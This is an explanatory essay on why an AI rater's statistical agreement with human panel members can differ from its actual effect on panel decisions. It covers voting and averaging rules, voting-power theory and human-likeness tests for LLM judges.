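# Why an AI rater's behavioural alignment with a human panel and its effect on the panel's decision can diverge

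## What it means for an AI rater to resemble a panel and to change its decision

A panel is a group of raters who each judge the same case. A set procedure then combines their judgements into one decision. Breast-screening services use panels to read mammograms, universities use them to mark essays, and researchers use them to label text. Some of the raters are now AI systems, mostly large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots).

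Suppose a company has three people vote "safe" or "unsafe" on whether to release an AI model's answer to a user, and follows the majority. It then replaces one of them with an AI rater. The company will want to know how closely the AI rater's votes resemble the people's votes, and how many answers the new panel releases or holds back that the old panel would have treated differently. The AI rater can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

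### From ratings to a decision

The usual aggregation rule for a yes-or-no question, meaning the procedure that combines the ratings, is majority vote. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, uses panels of ten human annotators. Each annotator reads an AI response together with the safety rule it might break and decides whether it does. The response takes the label that more than half of them chose. *BabelSafe* treats a five-to-five split as a tie and never counts it as agreement.

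Scores allow more choice. If the three people rate an answer's safety from 0 to 1, the company can take the mean or the median (the middle score) and release the answer if the result reaches a cutoff. Scores of 1, 1 and 0 have a median of 1 and a mean of 0.67, a value none of the three gave. With a cutoff of 0.7, the company would release the answer if it used the median and withhold it if it used the mean. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of LLMs in legal consultations that uses panels of three AI raters, treats the median as the counterpart of majority voting for continuous scores, because two raters who agree outweigh a third who is unusually strict or lenient. When one rater is excluded because it comes from the same vendor as the model under test, *DLawBench* averages the other two scores, since two raters have no majority.

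Medical screening often relies on arbitration, a further human review of the cases on which raters disagree. Two readers examine each mammogram, usually independently. Recalling every woman whom either reader flags would send more healthy women for further tests, so services can pass disputed cases to a third reader. The European Commission, in its guideline material on double reading, also allows the two readers to discuss these cases until they agree.

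### What resembling the humans can mean

Behavioural alignment is how closely an AI rater's ratings resemble those of the human raters, regardless of the panel's final decision. Researchers measure it in several ways, three of which are common and different enough to treat separately.

The most literal form of resemblance is giving the same verdict on each case. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how computer-vision models group shapes, defines behavioural agreement as the share of test images on which the model's response matches the human one. For silhouettes, the human response is the most common answer among ten observers. The study measures accuracy separately, against what the picture shows, so a model that recognises a silhouette most people fail to recognise raises its accuracy but lowers its agreement with people. The study also checks whether the model and people make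 errors on the same images more often than would be expected from their accuracy alone.

Correlation is a looser measure, which tracks whether two raters' scores rise and fall together but ignores how high or low the scores are. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, that an AI rater that is stricter than the humans by a constant amount can correlate highly with them even when its scores are far from theirs. They therefore also report the average size of the deviation, and they separately check agreement on pass or fail, at the pass mark of 4 on a scale from 0 to 18.

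The last meaning concerns the overall distribution of ratings, which covers how often a rater is harsh or lenient and how much of the scale it uses. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) treats this as separate from whether the rater's scores rise and fall with the humans' scores, since an AI rater can order cases much as people do and still give scores in a narrow band. On a single case, "distribution" refers to the split of opinion among people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares the votes of nine AI raters on each item with the labels of 100 human annotators, using total variation distance, the share of votes that would have to change for one split to match the other. If 60% of people and 90% of AI raters call an answer safe, the distance is 0.3, even though the majority of each group calls it safe.

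An example with five invented answers shows how much these measures can diverge. A human rater scores each answer's safety from 0 to 10, and 5 or more counts as "safe".

| Rater | Scores for the five answers | Same verdict as the human | Correlation with the human | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | | | 2 to 8 |
| AI rater A, always two points stricter | 0, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 | 0 to 6 |
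| AI rater B, same scores on different answers | 6, 2, 5, 8, 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.00 | 2 to 8 |
| AI rater C, always on the human's side of the cutoff | 4, 3, 7, 6, 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.42 | 3 to 7 |

Rater A's scores correlate perfectly with the human's, but it gets two verdicts "wrong". Rater B's scores have the same distribution as the human's, but they don't indicate which answers the human thought dangerous. Which of these matters depends partly on the aggregation rule. A majority vote uses only which side of the cutoff a score falls on, while an average uses the score itself.

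Counting matching verdicts has a weakness of its own. Suppose the humans label 95 of 100 answers safe and five unsafe, and an AI rater labels all 100 safe. The two agree on 95% of the answers, although this AI rater would have given the same label to any text at all. Chance-corrected measures deal with this by asking how much agreement would arise if each rater kept to their usual mix of labels but handed them out blindly. *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for evaluating AI systems that retrieve documents, gives the standard formula for one such measure, Cohen's kappa:

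κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the rater that never flags anything, pₑ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second AI rater labels five answers unsafe, three of which the humans also labelled unsafe. Observed agreement is only slightly higher, at 0.96, but chance agreement falls to 0.905, so kappa rises to 0.58.

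Kappa can also seem too low. A value of 0.58 seems middling for two raters who differ on four answers in a hundred. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures because, when one safety label dominates, the correction can lower the figure even though the raters usually match. Gwet's AC1, another coefficient that *ragR* offers, assumes less chance agreement as one label becomes more common. It would give the two AI raters above about 0.95 and 0.96, which hardly separates the one that catches three of the five unsafe answers from the one that catches none. For a safety panel, it seems more useful to report kappa with the raw count beside it.

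When a panel has more than two raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha to measure inter-annotator agreement, meaning how far the panel's members agree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) defines alpha as one minus the ratio of the disagreement within each text to the disagreement that the overall mix of labels would produce on its own. Some tests of human-likeness combine several measures. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first correlates an AI rater's scores with the human consensus, then checks whether the rater's average kappa with the humans lies within one standard deviation of the average kappa among the humans.

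### The panel that would otherwise have sat

The AI rater's effect on the decision is the difference between what the panel decides with it and what the panel would have decided on the same case with the person it replaced. Suppose the two remaining people split over an answer and the AI rater votes "unsafe", so the company holds the answer back. The AI rater has flipped the decision only if the person it replaced would have voted "safe". The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes in this way. Measuring it requires collecting the replaced person's vote too, and a company that has already stopped paying for that vote will not have it.

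Voting theory makes a similar distinction between success and decisiveness. A voter's success is the probability that their vote matches the outcome, while a vote is decisive when changing it would change the outcome.

An AI rater can join a panel by substitution, taking a human's seat, or by addition, taking an extra one. Sometimes the same panel counts as either, depending on which human panel it is compared with. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026), two people and an LLM independently labelled job postings for whether they asked for collaboration or communication skills, and the majority settled each label. The LLM is a substitution if the comparison is with three people, and an addition if it is with the two people alone. The comparison with two people also needs a rule for what they would have decided when they split. When an AI rater is added to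 a panel of three people, the panel with the AI can tie because it has four votes.

A study's design determines which of these quantities it can measure. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which examines the scoring of student responses, replaces each human rater in turn with an LLM and records the change in inter-annotator agreement. Although the LLM actually takes a rater's place on the panel, the study still measures resemblance, because agreement could fall without changing any final mark.

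de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, examined one AI system in both roles. As an additional reader, it flagged mammograms that the ordinary human process had not recalled, and human arbiters then looked at those again. In simulations, it took the second reader's place on cases where it agreed with the first reader. Two people still read every mammogram in the study, so the researchers could set each arrangement against the ordinary decision for the same woman. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examines a plainer substitution, with the AI tool in the second reader's seat and human arbitration after it. Under arbitration an AI rater's disagreement may do no more than send a case to another person, and its effect on the decision then depends on what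 that person makes of it.

So far we have assumed that the other members' votes stay the same whoever holds the last seat. This is reasonable when members vote separately. Nakamura and colleagues coded their texts themselves, without discussing difficult cases, and de Vries and colleagues did not show readers the AI output during ordinary reading and arbitration. On such a panel, anyone with the stored votes can replace one and recompute the decision.

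The calculation no longer works once members talk or see the AI rating before giving their own. The AI rater can then change the decision by influencing other people's votes, and the stored votes already include that influence. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two arrangements that differ on this point. In its "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI system judge a case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In the adviser arrangement, a person sees the AI system's recommendation and then makes the final decision. The adviser has no vote, so it can affect the decision only by influencing that person.

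### Whether the decision is correct

Changing a panel's decision can make it better or worse, so correctness is a third quantity, separate from the AI rater's resemblance to the panel and its effect on the decision. Correctness requires a right answer that does not depend on the vote. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of such an answer the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems, the mathematical results on how probable it is that a majority decides correctly. The assumption is safe for a mammogram, because a biopsy, surgery or years of follow-up will eventually show whether there was a cancer.

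"Safe to release" is a harder case. Resnick, Kong and colleagues, in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, point out that content moderation allows two readings. On the first, a platform's policy fixes the correct verdict on every post, and disagreement among raters is noise. On the second, a post that 90% of raters find dehumanising is more dehumanising than one that 60% do. For the second reading, they advise scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the results, rather than scoring it against the majority verdict, so that an error on a clear case lowers the score more than an error on a close one.

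When no independent test such as a biopsy exists, or its result comes too late to help, the human panel's verdict is often the only reference available. Nakamura and colleagues note that when an LLM and a human coder differ, the LLM may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the coding rule may allow both readings, and comparing their labels doesn't show which. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which agreement with human labels hides a difference in accuracy. If the human labels are right on 90% of items, a flawless classifier matches 90% of them. A classifier that is right on only 80% of items can also match 90% of the labels, if it repeats every human error and adds its own errors on another 10% of items. Also, if the old panel's verdict defines what is correct, every changed decision counts as an error, and no AI rater can improve on the people it replaces.

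Researchers' tests and arguments suggest three views of what should make an AI rater safe to deploy, though no organised groups defend them. On the likeness view, an AI rater can join the panel if its ratings resemble the human raters' ratings about as closely as the human raters' ratings resemble one another. Replacement tests, such as the one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), are based on this idea. On the decision view, safety depends on how many of the panel's decisions change and which ones, because people have to live with the decisions and may never see the ratings. On the correctness view, resemblance and change matter only if the panel gets more of its decisions right with the AI rater on it.

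## How agreement and effect come apart under voting and averaging

An AI rater that disagrees less with people can still change more of their decisions. Under an aggregation rule, only some disagreements change the decision, but the usual measures of resemblance count them all equally. The likeness view and the decision view can therefore approve different raters, so it matters which one a company holds.

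### Replacing one voter of three

Suppose three people, A, B and C, decide 100 cases by majority vote, and A and B agree on 85 of them. C's vote makes no difference in those 85 cases, because A and B already form a majority, but it decides the 15 cases on which A and B split.

Suppose one of two AI raters, X or Y, replaces C. X votes differently from C on 10 cases, all among the 15 on which A and B split. Y votes differently from C on 40 cases, all among the 85 on which A and B agree.

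| | Replacement X | Replacement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from C where A and B split (15 cases) | 10 | 0 |
| Differs from C where A and B agree (85 cases) | 0 | 40 |
| Agreement with C | 90% | 60% |
| Decisions changed | 10 | 0 |

Replacing C with X changes one in ten of the panel's decisions and replacing C with Y changes none, even though X agrees with C much more often. Correcting for chance widens this gap in agreement. If C, X and Y each call half the cases safe, Cohen's kappa with C is 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y.

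The general rule for a panel of three is that a decision flips when two things happen on the same case: the replacement votes differently from C, and A and B split. So

flip rate = P(A and B split) × P(replacement differs from C, given that A and B split)

This is 0.15 × 10/15 = 0.10 for X and 0.15 × 0 = 0 for Y. On a larger panel with an odd number of seats, the condition "A and B split" becomes "the other members split evenly". On a panel of five, for example, the other four must split two against two.

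A decision flips only when A and B split and the replacement differs from C, so the flip rate can't exceed the rate of either. A replacement that differs from C on 10% of cases can flip at most 10% of decisions. A and B split on at most 15% of cases, so no replacement can flip more than 15% of decisions. The company can calculate this second limit from its old votes before it chooses an AI rater. Both limits hold only if members vote separately and the AI system fills only one seat.

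High agreement therefore limits how many decisions a replacement can flip. A replacement that matches C on 99% of cases can flip at most 1% of decisions, wherever its disagreements fall. This limit is weak at the levels of agreement that people often reach with one another. At 90% agreement, the flip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and at 60%, anywhere from 0 to 15%. There is also a minimum flip rate, but it rarely matters here because a replacement is certain to flip a decision only if it differs from C on more than 85 cases.

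Agreement would be a fair guide to the flip rate if a replacement's disagreements with C were unrelated to whether A and B split. X's 10% disagreement would then flip about 1.5% of decisions and Y's 40% about 6%, so the ranking by agreement would be right. The ranking fails in the example because X's disagreements cluster on cases where A and B split, and Y's on cases where they agree. Some clustering of X's kind seems likely in practice, since A and B tend to split on borderline cases, where a replacement is also most likely to disagree with C. An AI rater that misreads a dialect everyone else on the panel understands would instead disagree in Y's way, on cases that the people find easy.

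The result also depends on whether the AI rater is compared with C or with the old panel's decisions. Suppose C voted against A and B on 40 of the 85 cases, and Y differs from C there because it sides with A and B. Y then agrees with C on 60% of cases and with the old decisions on all of them. X copies C's 40 dissents and also departs from C on ten of the split cases, so it agrees with the old decisions only half the time. Disagreement with the old decisions is also an upper limit on flips, because a decision can flip only if the replacement votes against the old outcome. In this example, agreement with the old decisions is a better guide to flips than agreement with C. If C had instead sided with A and B on all 85 cases, X would match 90% of the old decisions and Y 60%, even though X would flip more decisions than Y.

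A different voting rule can reverse the result even if X and Y cast the same votes. Suppose the company releases an answer only if all three members vote "safe". When A and B split, one of them has voted "unsafe", so the company holds the answer back however the third member votes. X's ten disagreements therefore no longer change any decisions. Y's disagreements change the decision whenever A and B both vote "safe", so if all 40 fall on such answers, Y changes 40 decisions. In general, a replacement changes a decision when it votes differently from the person it replaced and that vote determines the outcome. The voting rule determines when that happens.

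When an AI rater joins a panel of three people as a fourth member, its effect depends on the rule for breaking ties. If the people's decision stands after a tie, the AI rater never changes the decision, however often it disagrees. If a tie means holding the answer back, the AI rater can block an answer that the people would have released by two votes to one. It cannot release an answer that they would have held back, because its vote for "safe" at best produces a tie.

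Arbitration is equivalent to a majority vote of three readers, provided the arbiter judges the case as they would have without knowing that it was disputed. If the first two readers agree, they already form a majority, and if they disagree, the arbiter's vote creates one. Replacing the second reader with an AI rater therefore changes a decision only if the AI rater disagrees with the person it replaced and the arbiter would disagree with the first reader. A screening service can't calculate from its ordinary records how often both conditions hold, because the arbiter never reads the cases on which the first two readers agreed.

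### Means and medians

Averaging works differently, because every disagreement in scores moves the result at least a little. Suppose n people give a case scores with a mean of m, and an AI rater adds a score of x. The new mean is (nm + x)/(n + 1). Subtracting the old mean m gives the change:

change in the mean = (x − m)/(n + 1)

Suppose three people score answers from 0 to 100, and an AI rater always scores 8 points above their mean. Its scores correlate perfectly with that mean, but averaging them with the three human scores raises every result by 8/4 = 2 points. If a company releases answers that average at least 60, adding the AI rater makes it also release every answer whose human mean was at least 58 but below 60.

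The number of answers that change depends on where the human means lie, which the correlation does not measure. If the means are spread evenly between 50 and 70, one answer in ten changes from "hold back" to "release". If the answers are all clearly good or clearly bad, perhaps none change. Every change is towards release, so this rater is more worrying for a safety panel than one that changes as many decisions but errs in both directions.

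A rater with the opposite profile might give every answer exactly 60. Because its scores never vary, their correlation with the human scores is undefined, and they provide no information about any answer. Yet adding this rater changes no decisions, because it moves every mean towards the cutoff but never across it. A human mean of 56 becomes 57, and a human mean of 64 becomes 63.

When the AI rater replaces C instead of joining as a fourth member, the mean of n scores moves by (x − c)/n, where x is the replacement's score and c is the score C would have given. On a panel of three, a replacement that scores 8 points above C raises the mean by about 2.7 points. Unlike in the voting example, flipped decisions can outnumber disagreements over verdicts, and a replacement could flip decisions even if its verdict matched C's in every case. Suppose A and B both give an answer 55, C gives it 62, and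 the replacement gives it 90. C and the replacement both score the answer above the cutoff, so their verdicts match. But the mean rises from 57.3 to 66.7, and the company releases an answer it would otherwise have held back.

Taking the median of three scores limits how far replacing one rater can move the result. If the two remaining scores are a and b, with a no higher than b, the median is a when the replacement's score x is below a, b when x is above b, and x itself when x lies between them. The median is therefore between a and b both before and after the replacement, so the replacement can't move it by more than b − a.

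Suppose A scores an answer 55, B scores it 63 and C scores it 58, so the median is 58. If C's replacement scores it 100, the median rises only to 63, while the mean rises from 58.7 to 72.7. The median is more sensitive than the mean to scores between A's and B's. If the replacement scores the answer 61, three points above C, the median rises by three points and the mean by only one. With a cutoff of 60, the company would now release the answer if it used the median, but would still hold it back if it used the mean.

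With a cutoff of 60, the median of three scores gives the same decision as a majority vote, because the middle score reaches 60 exactly when at least two of the three scores do. The flip-rate rule therefore still applies. A and B "split" when their scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, and in those cases the replacement flips the decision when its score falls on the opposite side from C's.

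With a fourth score, the median becomes the average of the two middle scores. If the three people give 55, 58 and 63, an AI rater that adds any score of 63 or more raises the median from 58 to 60.5. That is enough for release, even though two of the three people scored the answer below 60. The added score can move the median by at most half the distance to the next human score, so the median limits the AI rater's effect more when the people's scores are closer together.

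### Success and decisiveness

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure voting power. A committee member may be on the winning side most of the time because their vote carries weight, or because they usually want what the majority wants. Voting theory therefore separates a voter's success (S), the probability that the outcome matches their vote, from their decisiveness (D), the probability that changing their vote would change the outcome.

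The distinction has an untidy history, which Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, describe as a series of reinventions. They find both ideas in a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, whose main research was in genetics and psychiatry. Penrose measured a voter's power by how far the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, and stated without proof that this excess is half the probability of being decisive. In symbols,

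S = 1/2 + D/2

Penrose assumed that everyone votes independently, as if tossing a fair coin. When a voter is decisive, the outcome follows their vote, so they always succeed. When they aren't decisive, the other votes have already fixed the outcome, and their vote matches it half the time. So S = D + (1 − D)/2, which simplifies to the formula.

For any one of three such voters under majority rule, the other two split half the time, so D = 1/2 and the formula gives S = 3/4. Counting gives the same answer, because the three can vote in eight equally likely ways and each voter is on the winning side in six of them.

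Researchers largely forgot Penrose's work, and the political scientist Douglas Rae approached the subject through success. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) asked how many members of a committee should have to agree before it imposes a policy, and compared rules by how often a member would get their way. For majority rule in a committee of five, Rae gives 11 times in 16. The formula gives the same answer, since the other four members divide evenly with probability 3/8. In 1979 Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley proved the link between Rae's measure and a measure of decisiveness that the lawyer John Banzhaf had proposed in the 1960s. Many scholars then treated success as decisiveness on a different scale.

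The philosopher Brian Barry distinguished agreement from effect in a 1980 article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and decisiveness as how much trying adds to that probability (quoted in Lukes and Haglund, 2005, *Power and Luck*). Success is the sum of the two. Lukes and Haglund illustrate luck with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful.

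Later authors kept Barry's sum but divided success differently. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on voting rules for the European Union, uses "luck" to mean success in cases where the voter isn't decisive. If three voters each toss a coin, each has a success of 3/4. Barry's version divides this into luck of 1/2 and decisiveness of 1/4, while the later version divides it into luck of 1/4 and decisiveness of 1/2. The later version suits panels better because its decisiveness is the share of cases in which the seat's vote determines the outcome. In the example with A, B and C, that share is 15% for whoever holds the third seat.

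### When votes are correlated

The derivation of S = 1/2 + D/2 assumes that a voter who isn't decisive matches the outcome only half the time. This holds if their vote is unrelated to everyone else's, but raters on a panel all look at the same case. If an answer is obviously dangerous, most of them will vote "unsafe", and those who do will match the outcome without being decisive.

In the extreme case, all three voters always vote the same way. Each voter's success is 1, because they are always on the winning side, and their decisiveness is 0, because the other two never split. The formula would have given a success of 1/2. A dictator, whose vote alone decides, also has a success of 1 but a decisiveness of 1, so a success of 1 does not show whether a voter's vote ever decides the outcome.

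*Success versus decisiveness* proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely, which is the coin-tossing assumption. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue more generally that measuring either success or decisiveness requires both the voting rule and a description of how voters behave. An AI rater's success and decisiveness can therefore both change when the other panel members change, even if its own votes stay the same.

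*Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch, 2017) compares two models of how people vote, and this comparison is the easiest way to see the effect of correlation. In the Penrose-Banzhaf model, each voter decides by an independent fair coin toss. In the Shapley-Shubik model, all voters share the same probability of voting "yes", which is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each proposal. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, describe this probability as the proposal's "level of acceptability", since nearly everyone supports some proposals, nearly everyone rejects others, and some are controversial. They prefer this model for the Council because support from some countries makes support from others more likely. It probably suits a panel of raters better too, because raters will tend to agree on answers that are plainly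 safe or plainly dangerous.

Kirsch's formulas give the following values for three voters under majority rule. The table adds the two extreme cases for comparison.

| Three voters | Decisiveness, D | Success, S | What 1/2 + D/2 would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coins (Penrose-Banzhaf) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Shared probability of "yes" (Shapley-Shubik) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Always unanimous | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
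| One voter is a dictator (that voter's figures) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The votes are more alike in the second row than in the first, so each voter is on the winning side more often (success) but is decisive less often.

The contrast grows with the number of voters. Success falls towards 1/2 in the Penrose-Banzhaf model but stays near 3/4 in the Shapley-Shubik model, which surprised Kirsch. With 101 voters, a voter in the Shapley-Shubik model is on the winning side more often than one in the Penrose-Banzhaf model (about 0.75 versus 0.54) but is decisive less often (about 0.01 versus 0.08).

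If a company reports how often its AI rater "agreed with the panel", and the rater's vote helped decide the outcome, that vote can inflate the figure. If, as before, C sided with A and B on all 85 cases where those two agreed, X matches the new panel's decision on all 100 cases, because it copies C on the 85 and settles the other 15 itself. Y matches the new panel's decision on only 60. X has a perfect record despite changing ten decisions, partly because each changed decision counts as a match with X's own vote. To avoid this, the company has to compare the AI rater's votes with the old panel's decisions, or leave its vote out of the decision before comparing.

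A company could be misled in a similar way by comparing how often the panel releases an answer when the AI rater votes "safe" with how often it does so when the rater votes "unsafe". Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as the probability of an outcome when the voter supports it minus its probability when the voter opposes it. When votes are independent, this difference equals decisiveness. If the panel's members always agree, however, the panel releases every answer that the AI rater calls safe and none that it calls unsafe. The difference is then 1, its highest possible value, even though replacing the AI rater's vote would never change the panel's decision.

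An AI rater's overall success rate can also hide a difference between how often its "yes" votes and its "no" votes succeed. *Success versus decisiveness* separates these two rates, which differ greatly under strict rules. Under the voting rule agreed at Nice in 2000 for an enlarged European Union, with all patterns of votes equally likely, a proposal that Germany supported would pass about 6% of the time and one that it opposed would fail about 99% of the time. If three raters vote by tossing coins and an answer is released only when all three vote "safe", a "safe" vote succeeds a quarter of the time and an "unsafe" vote always succeeds. The probability of being decisive is 1/4 for either vote. A company worried about dangerous releases would want separate success rates for "safe" and "unsafe" votes.

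When panel members vote in turn, an arbiter who settles only disputed cases wins every vote they cast, but may disagree with a decision the first two readers agreed on and never get to vote on it. In *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, van den Brink and Steffen (2012) use "satisfaction" for getting the outcome one wanted, whether or not one acted. They show that success and satisfaction coincide when everyone votes at once but can differ when voting is sequential. The arbiter's perfect success is therefore weak evidence of how often they would endorse the panel's decisions.

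*Success versus decisiveness* argues that success is usually the better basis for judging a voting rule, because voters care more about getting the result they voted for than about having been crucial to it. It cites an observer of the Nice negotiations who saw hardly any sign that governments were seeking pivotal positions. According to the observer, they wanted to protect their national interests and were content to be one of several like-minded countries. This argument makes sense for governments, which have a stake in the outcome, but it doesn't apply to an AI rater, because a company has no reason to want its rater on the winning side for the rater's own sake.

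How often the remaining people are on the winning side doesn't reliably show whether decisions changed either. When A and B disagree, the third vote decides which of them wins, so each of X's ten flips takes a win from one and gives it to the other. If five flips go each way, A and B each win as often as before, even though ten decisions have changed.

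## The case for judging AI raters by their likeness to human raters

An AI rater's agreement with people is an unreliable guide to how many decisions it changes, but there are still good reasons to judge the rater by that agreement. One is that, for many questions, only human judgement makes a label right. In such cases, Resnick and colleagues advise measuring agreement with individual people. That agreement is what the company wants, and it has no better standard for judging the rater.

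Resnick and colleagues recommend the same measure for some questions that have a right answer, when a mistake on an obvious case does more harm than a mistake on a borderline one. A hospital might face greater legal liability for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than for missing one that 60% would have caught. The case for judging raters by their likeness to humans is weaker when a right answer exists, all mistakes do equal harm and nobody can observe the answer. Resnick and colleagues prove that comparing two classifiers against a human panel, however large, is then not guaranteed to favour the same one as comparing them against the true answers. They think such cases are uncommon, but deciding whether an answer is "safe to release" may be one, if the answer either would or wouldn't help someone do harm and the company never finds out which.

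A company can also test likeness before deployment, often with about 100 cases that people have already labelled. It doesn't have to wait for outcomes such as biopsy results, which is an advantage over the correctness view but not over the decision view, since the company can calculate a flip rate from the same labels.

A measure of likeness also stays useful when the aggregation rule changes. Under any rule that uses only the ratings of the case at hand, a replacement can't change more decisions than the number of cases on which it differs from the person it replaces. If the rule takes a mean or median, those cases include any where the scores differ, even if the verdicts match. A flip rate measured under majority vote, by contrast, may be wrong for a company that later requires unanimity, as it was for replacements X and Y.

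To benefit from this limit, the AI rater has to match the person it replaces case by case. Most tests of likeness use the looser standard of whether the AI rater agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Recent LLMs often meet this standard. Nakamura and colleagues repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each, and compared 13 LLMs with three human coders. Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and more often than paid crowd workers did.

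### Comparing like with like

Because people disagree, an AI rater's score means little without a human score to compare it with. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, point out that even a human annotator would not match the majority label every time. An accuracy of 80% would be poor if a typical person reached 95% on the same task, but good if a typical person reached 75%.

It is easy to make this comparison unfairly. Suppose a company correlates an AI rater's scores with the average of three people's scores, and then compares the result with the correlation between two individual people. The average is an easier target than any one person, because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks. If the people's scores have equal spread, the size of the advantage follows from a standard formula:

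correlation with the mean of n people = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)h))

Here r is the AI rater's average correlation with one person, and h is the average correlation between two people.

In a real example from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, five AI raters and three people scored answers in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the checkable requirements of its task, the AI raters' average correlation with one person was 0.418, and the average correlation between two people was 0.474. The AI raters' correlation with the mean of the three people was higher, at 0.519, which matches the formula. A fourth person who correlated with each of the others at 0.474 would reach about 0.59 against the same mean, so the AI raters still agreed with the panel less than such a person would, even though 0.519 is higher than 0.474.

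The remedy is to hold one person out and score both that person and the AI rater against the mean of the other two. The study reports the results as angles, which correspond to correlations of about 0.49 for the AI raters and 0.55 for the held-out person. The AI raters were fairly close to the human level on this question, but still below it. The gap was much larger on two more subjective questions, where the AI raters' correlation with one person was 58% and 66% of the correlation between two people.

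The alternative annotator test uses the same principle. Suppose A, B and C have labelled the same cases. The researcher first sets A aside and calculates, for each case, what share of the remaining people (B and C) chose the AI rater's label and what share chose A's label. The AI rater gets a point if its share is at least as high as A's, and A gets a point if A's share is at least as high as the AI rater's. A tie gives both a point. If ρ stands for the share of cases on which each earns a point, the AI rater beats A when a statistical test shows that

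ρ(AI) > ρ(A) − ε

The allowance ε accounts for the higher cost of human labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* sets it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so an AI rater can lose to an expert by a fairly wide margin and still count as the winner. The researcher repeats the comparison with B and C held out, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the AI rater if it beats at least half of the people. To compare several AI raters, the researcher averages each one's ρ(AI) over the people, which gives its "average advantage probability".

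In trials with six GPT-4o-era LLMs, at least one LLM passed on nine of ten datasets under some prompting method. Results varied even within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every LLM passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A clinic that looked only at the overall result could therefore accept an AI rater that fails on the features the clinic most needs it to judge.

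### Testing the agreement of the whole panel

A second approach puts the AI rater on the panel and checks whether inter-annotator agreement changes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) calls its version a "Statistical Turing Test", because the AI rater passes if its presence is statistically indistinguishable from a person's. The test compares Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel with its value after the LLM replaces each person in turn.

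A bootstrap estimates how much alpha varies by chance by recalculating it on many new samples drawn from the original cases, with repeats allowed. Every panel uses the same samples, so differences between panels don't come from one panel having easier cases. Two one-sided tests then check whether the mixed panels' agreement is within a set margin of the human panel's.

The LLM passed on MovieLens 100K, a set of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, a set of political statements that people rate for truthfulness (p = 0.155). On PolitiFact, the data could not rule out a difference between the LLM and the people larger than the margin, but this doesn't prove that they differed. The choice of margin therefore matters a lot. The original test sets it by multiplying the gap in agreement between two groups of humans by a factor, and Omar and colleagues note that He and colleagues recommend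 no particular value for that factor.

AltRA-Test, which Omar, Dror and their co-authors released in November 2026, also compares the agreement of human and mixed panels. Unlike the two earlier tests, it doesn't need the same people to label every case. This is a practical advantage, since 11 of their 20 datasets don't meet that requirement. The test works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of cases.
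2. For each case, draw k human labels, usually three. These form the human panel.
3. Replace one of the k labels, chosen at random, with the AI rater's label. This gives the mixed panel.
4. Calculate the agreement of the human panels, R_h, and of the mixed panels, R_m, across all cases in the sample.
5. Repeat, for example 300 times.

The substitution gap is the change in agreement:

Δ = R_m − R_h

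A negative gap means that the AI rater has made the panel less consistent. The test allows a small loss, up to the margin

ε = c(k_c/k)(1 − R_h)

The term 1 − R_h is the disagreement among the people, so the margin is wider on tasks where people disagree more. The constant c, 0.1 by default, is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept. The ratio k_c/k adjusts for panel size, because replacing one of ten labels changes agreement less than replacing one of three. Here k_c, three by default, is the panel size for which the researcher chose c. If three people have an agreement of 0.6, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The AI rater passes if Δ + ε is above zero in at least about 95% of the bootstrap samples.

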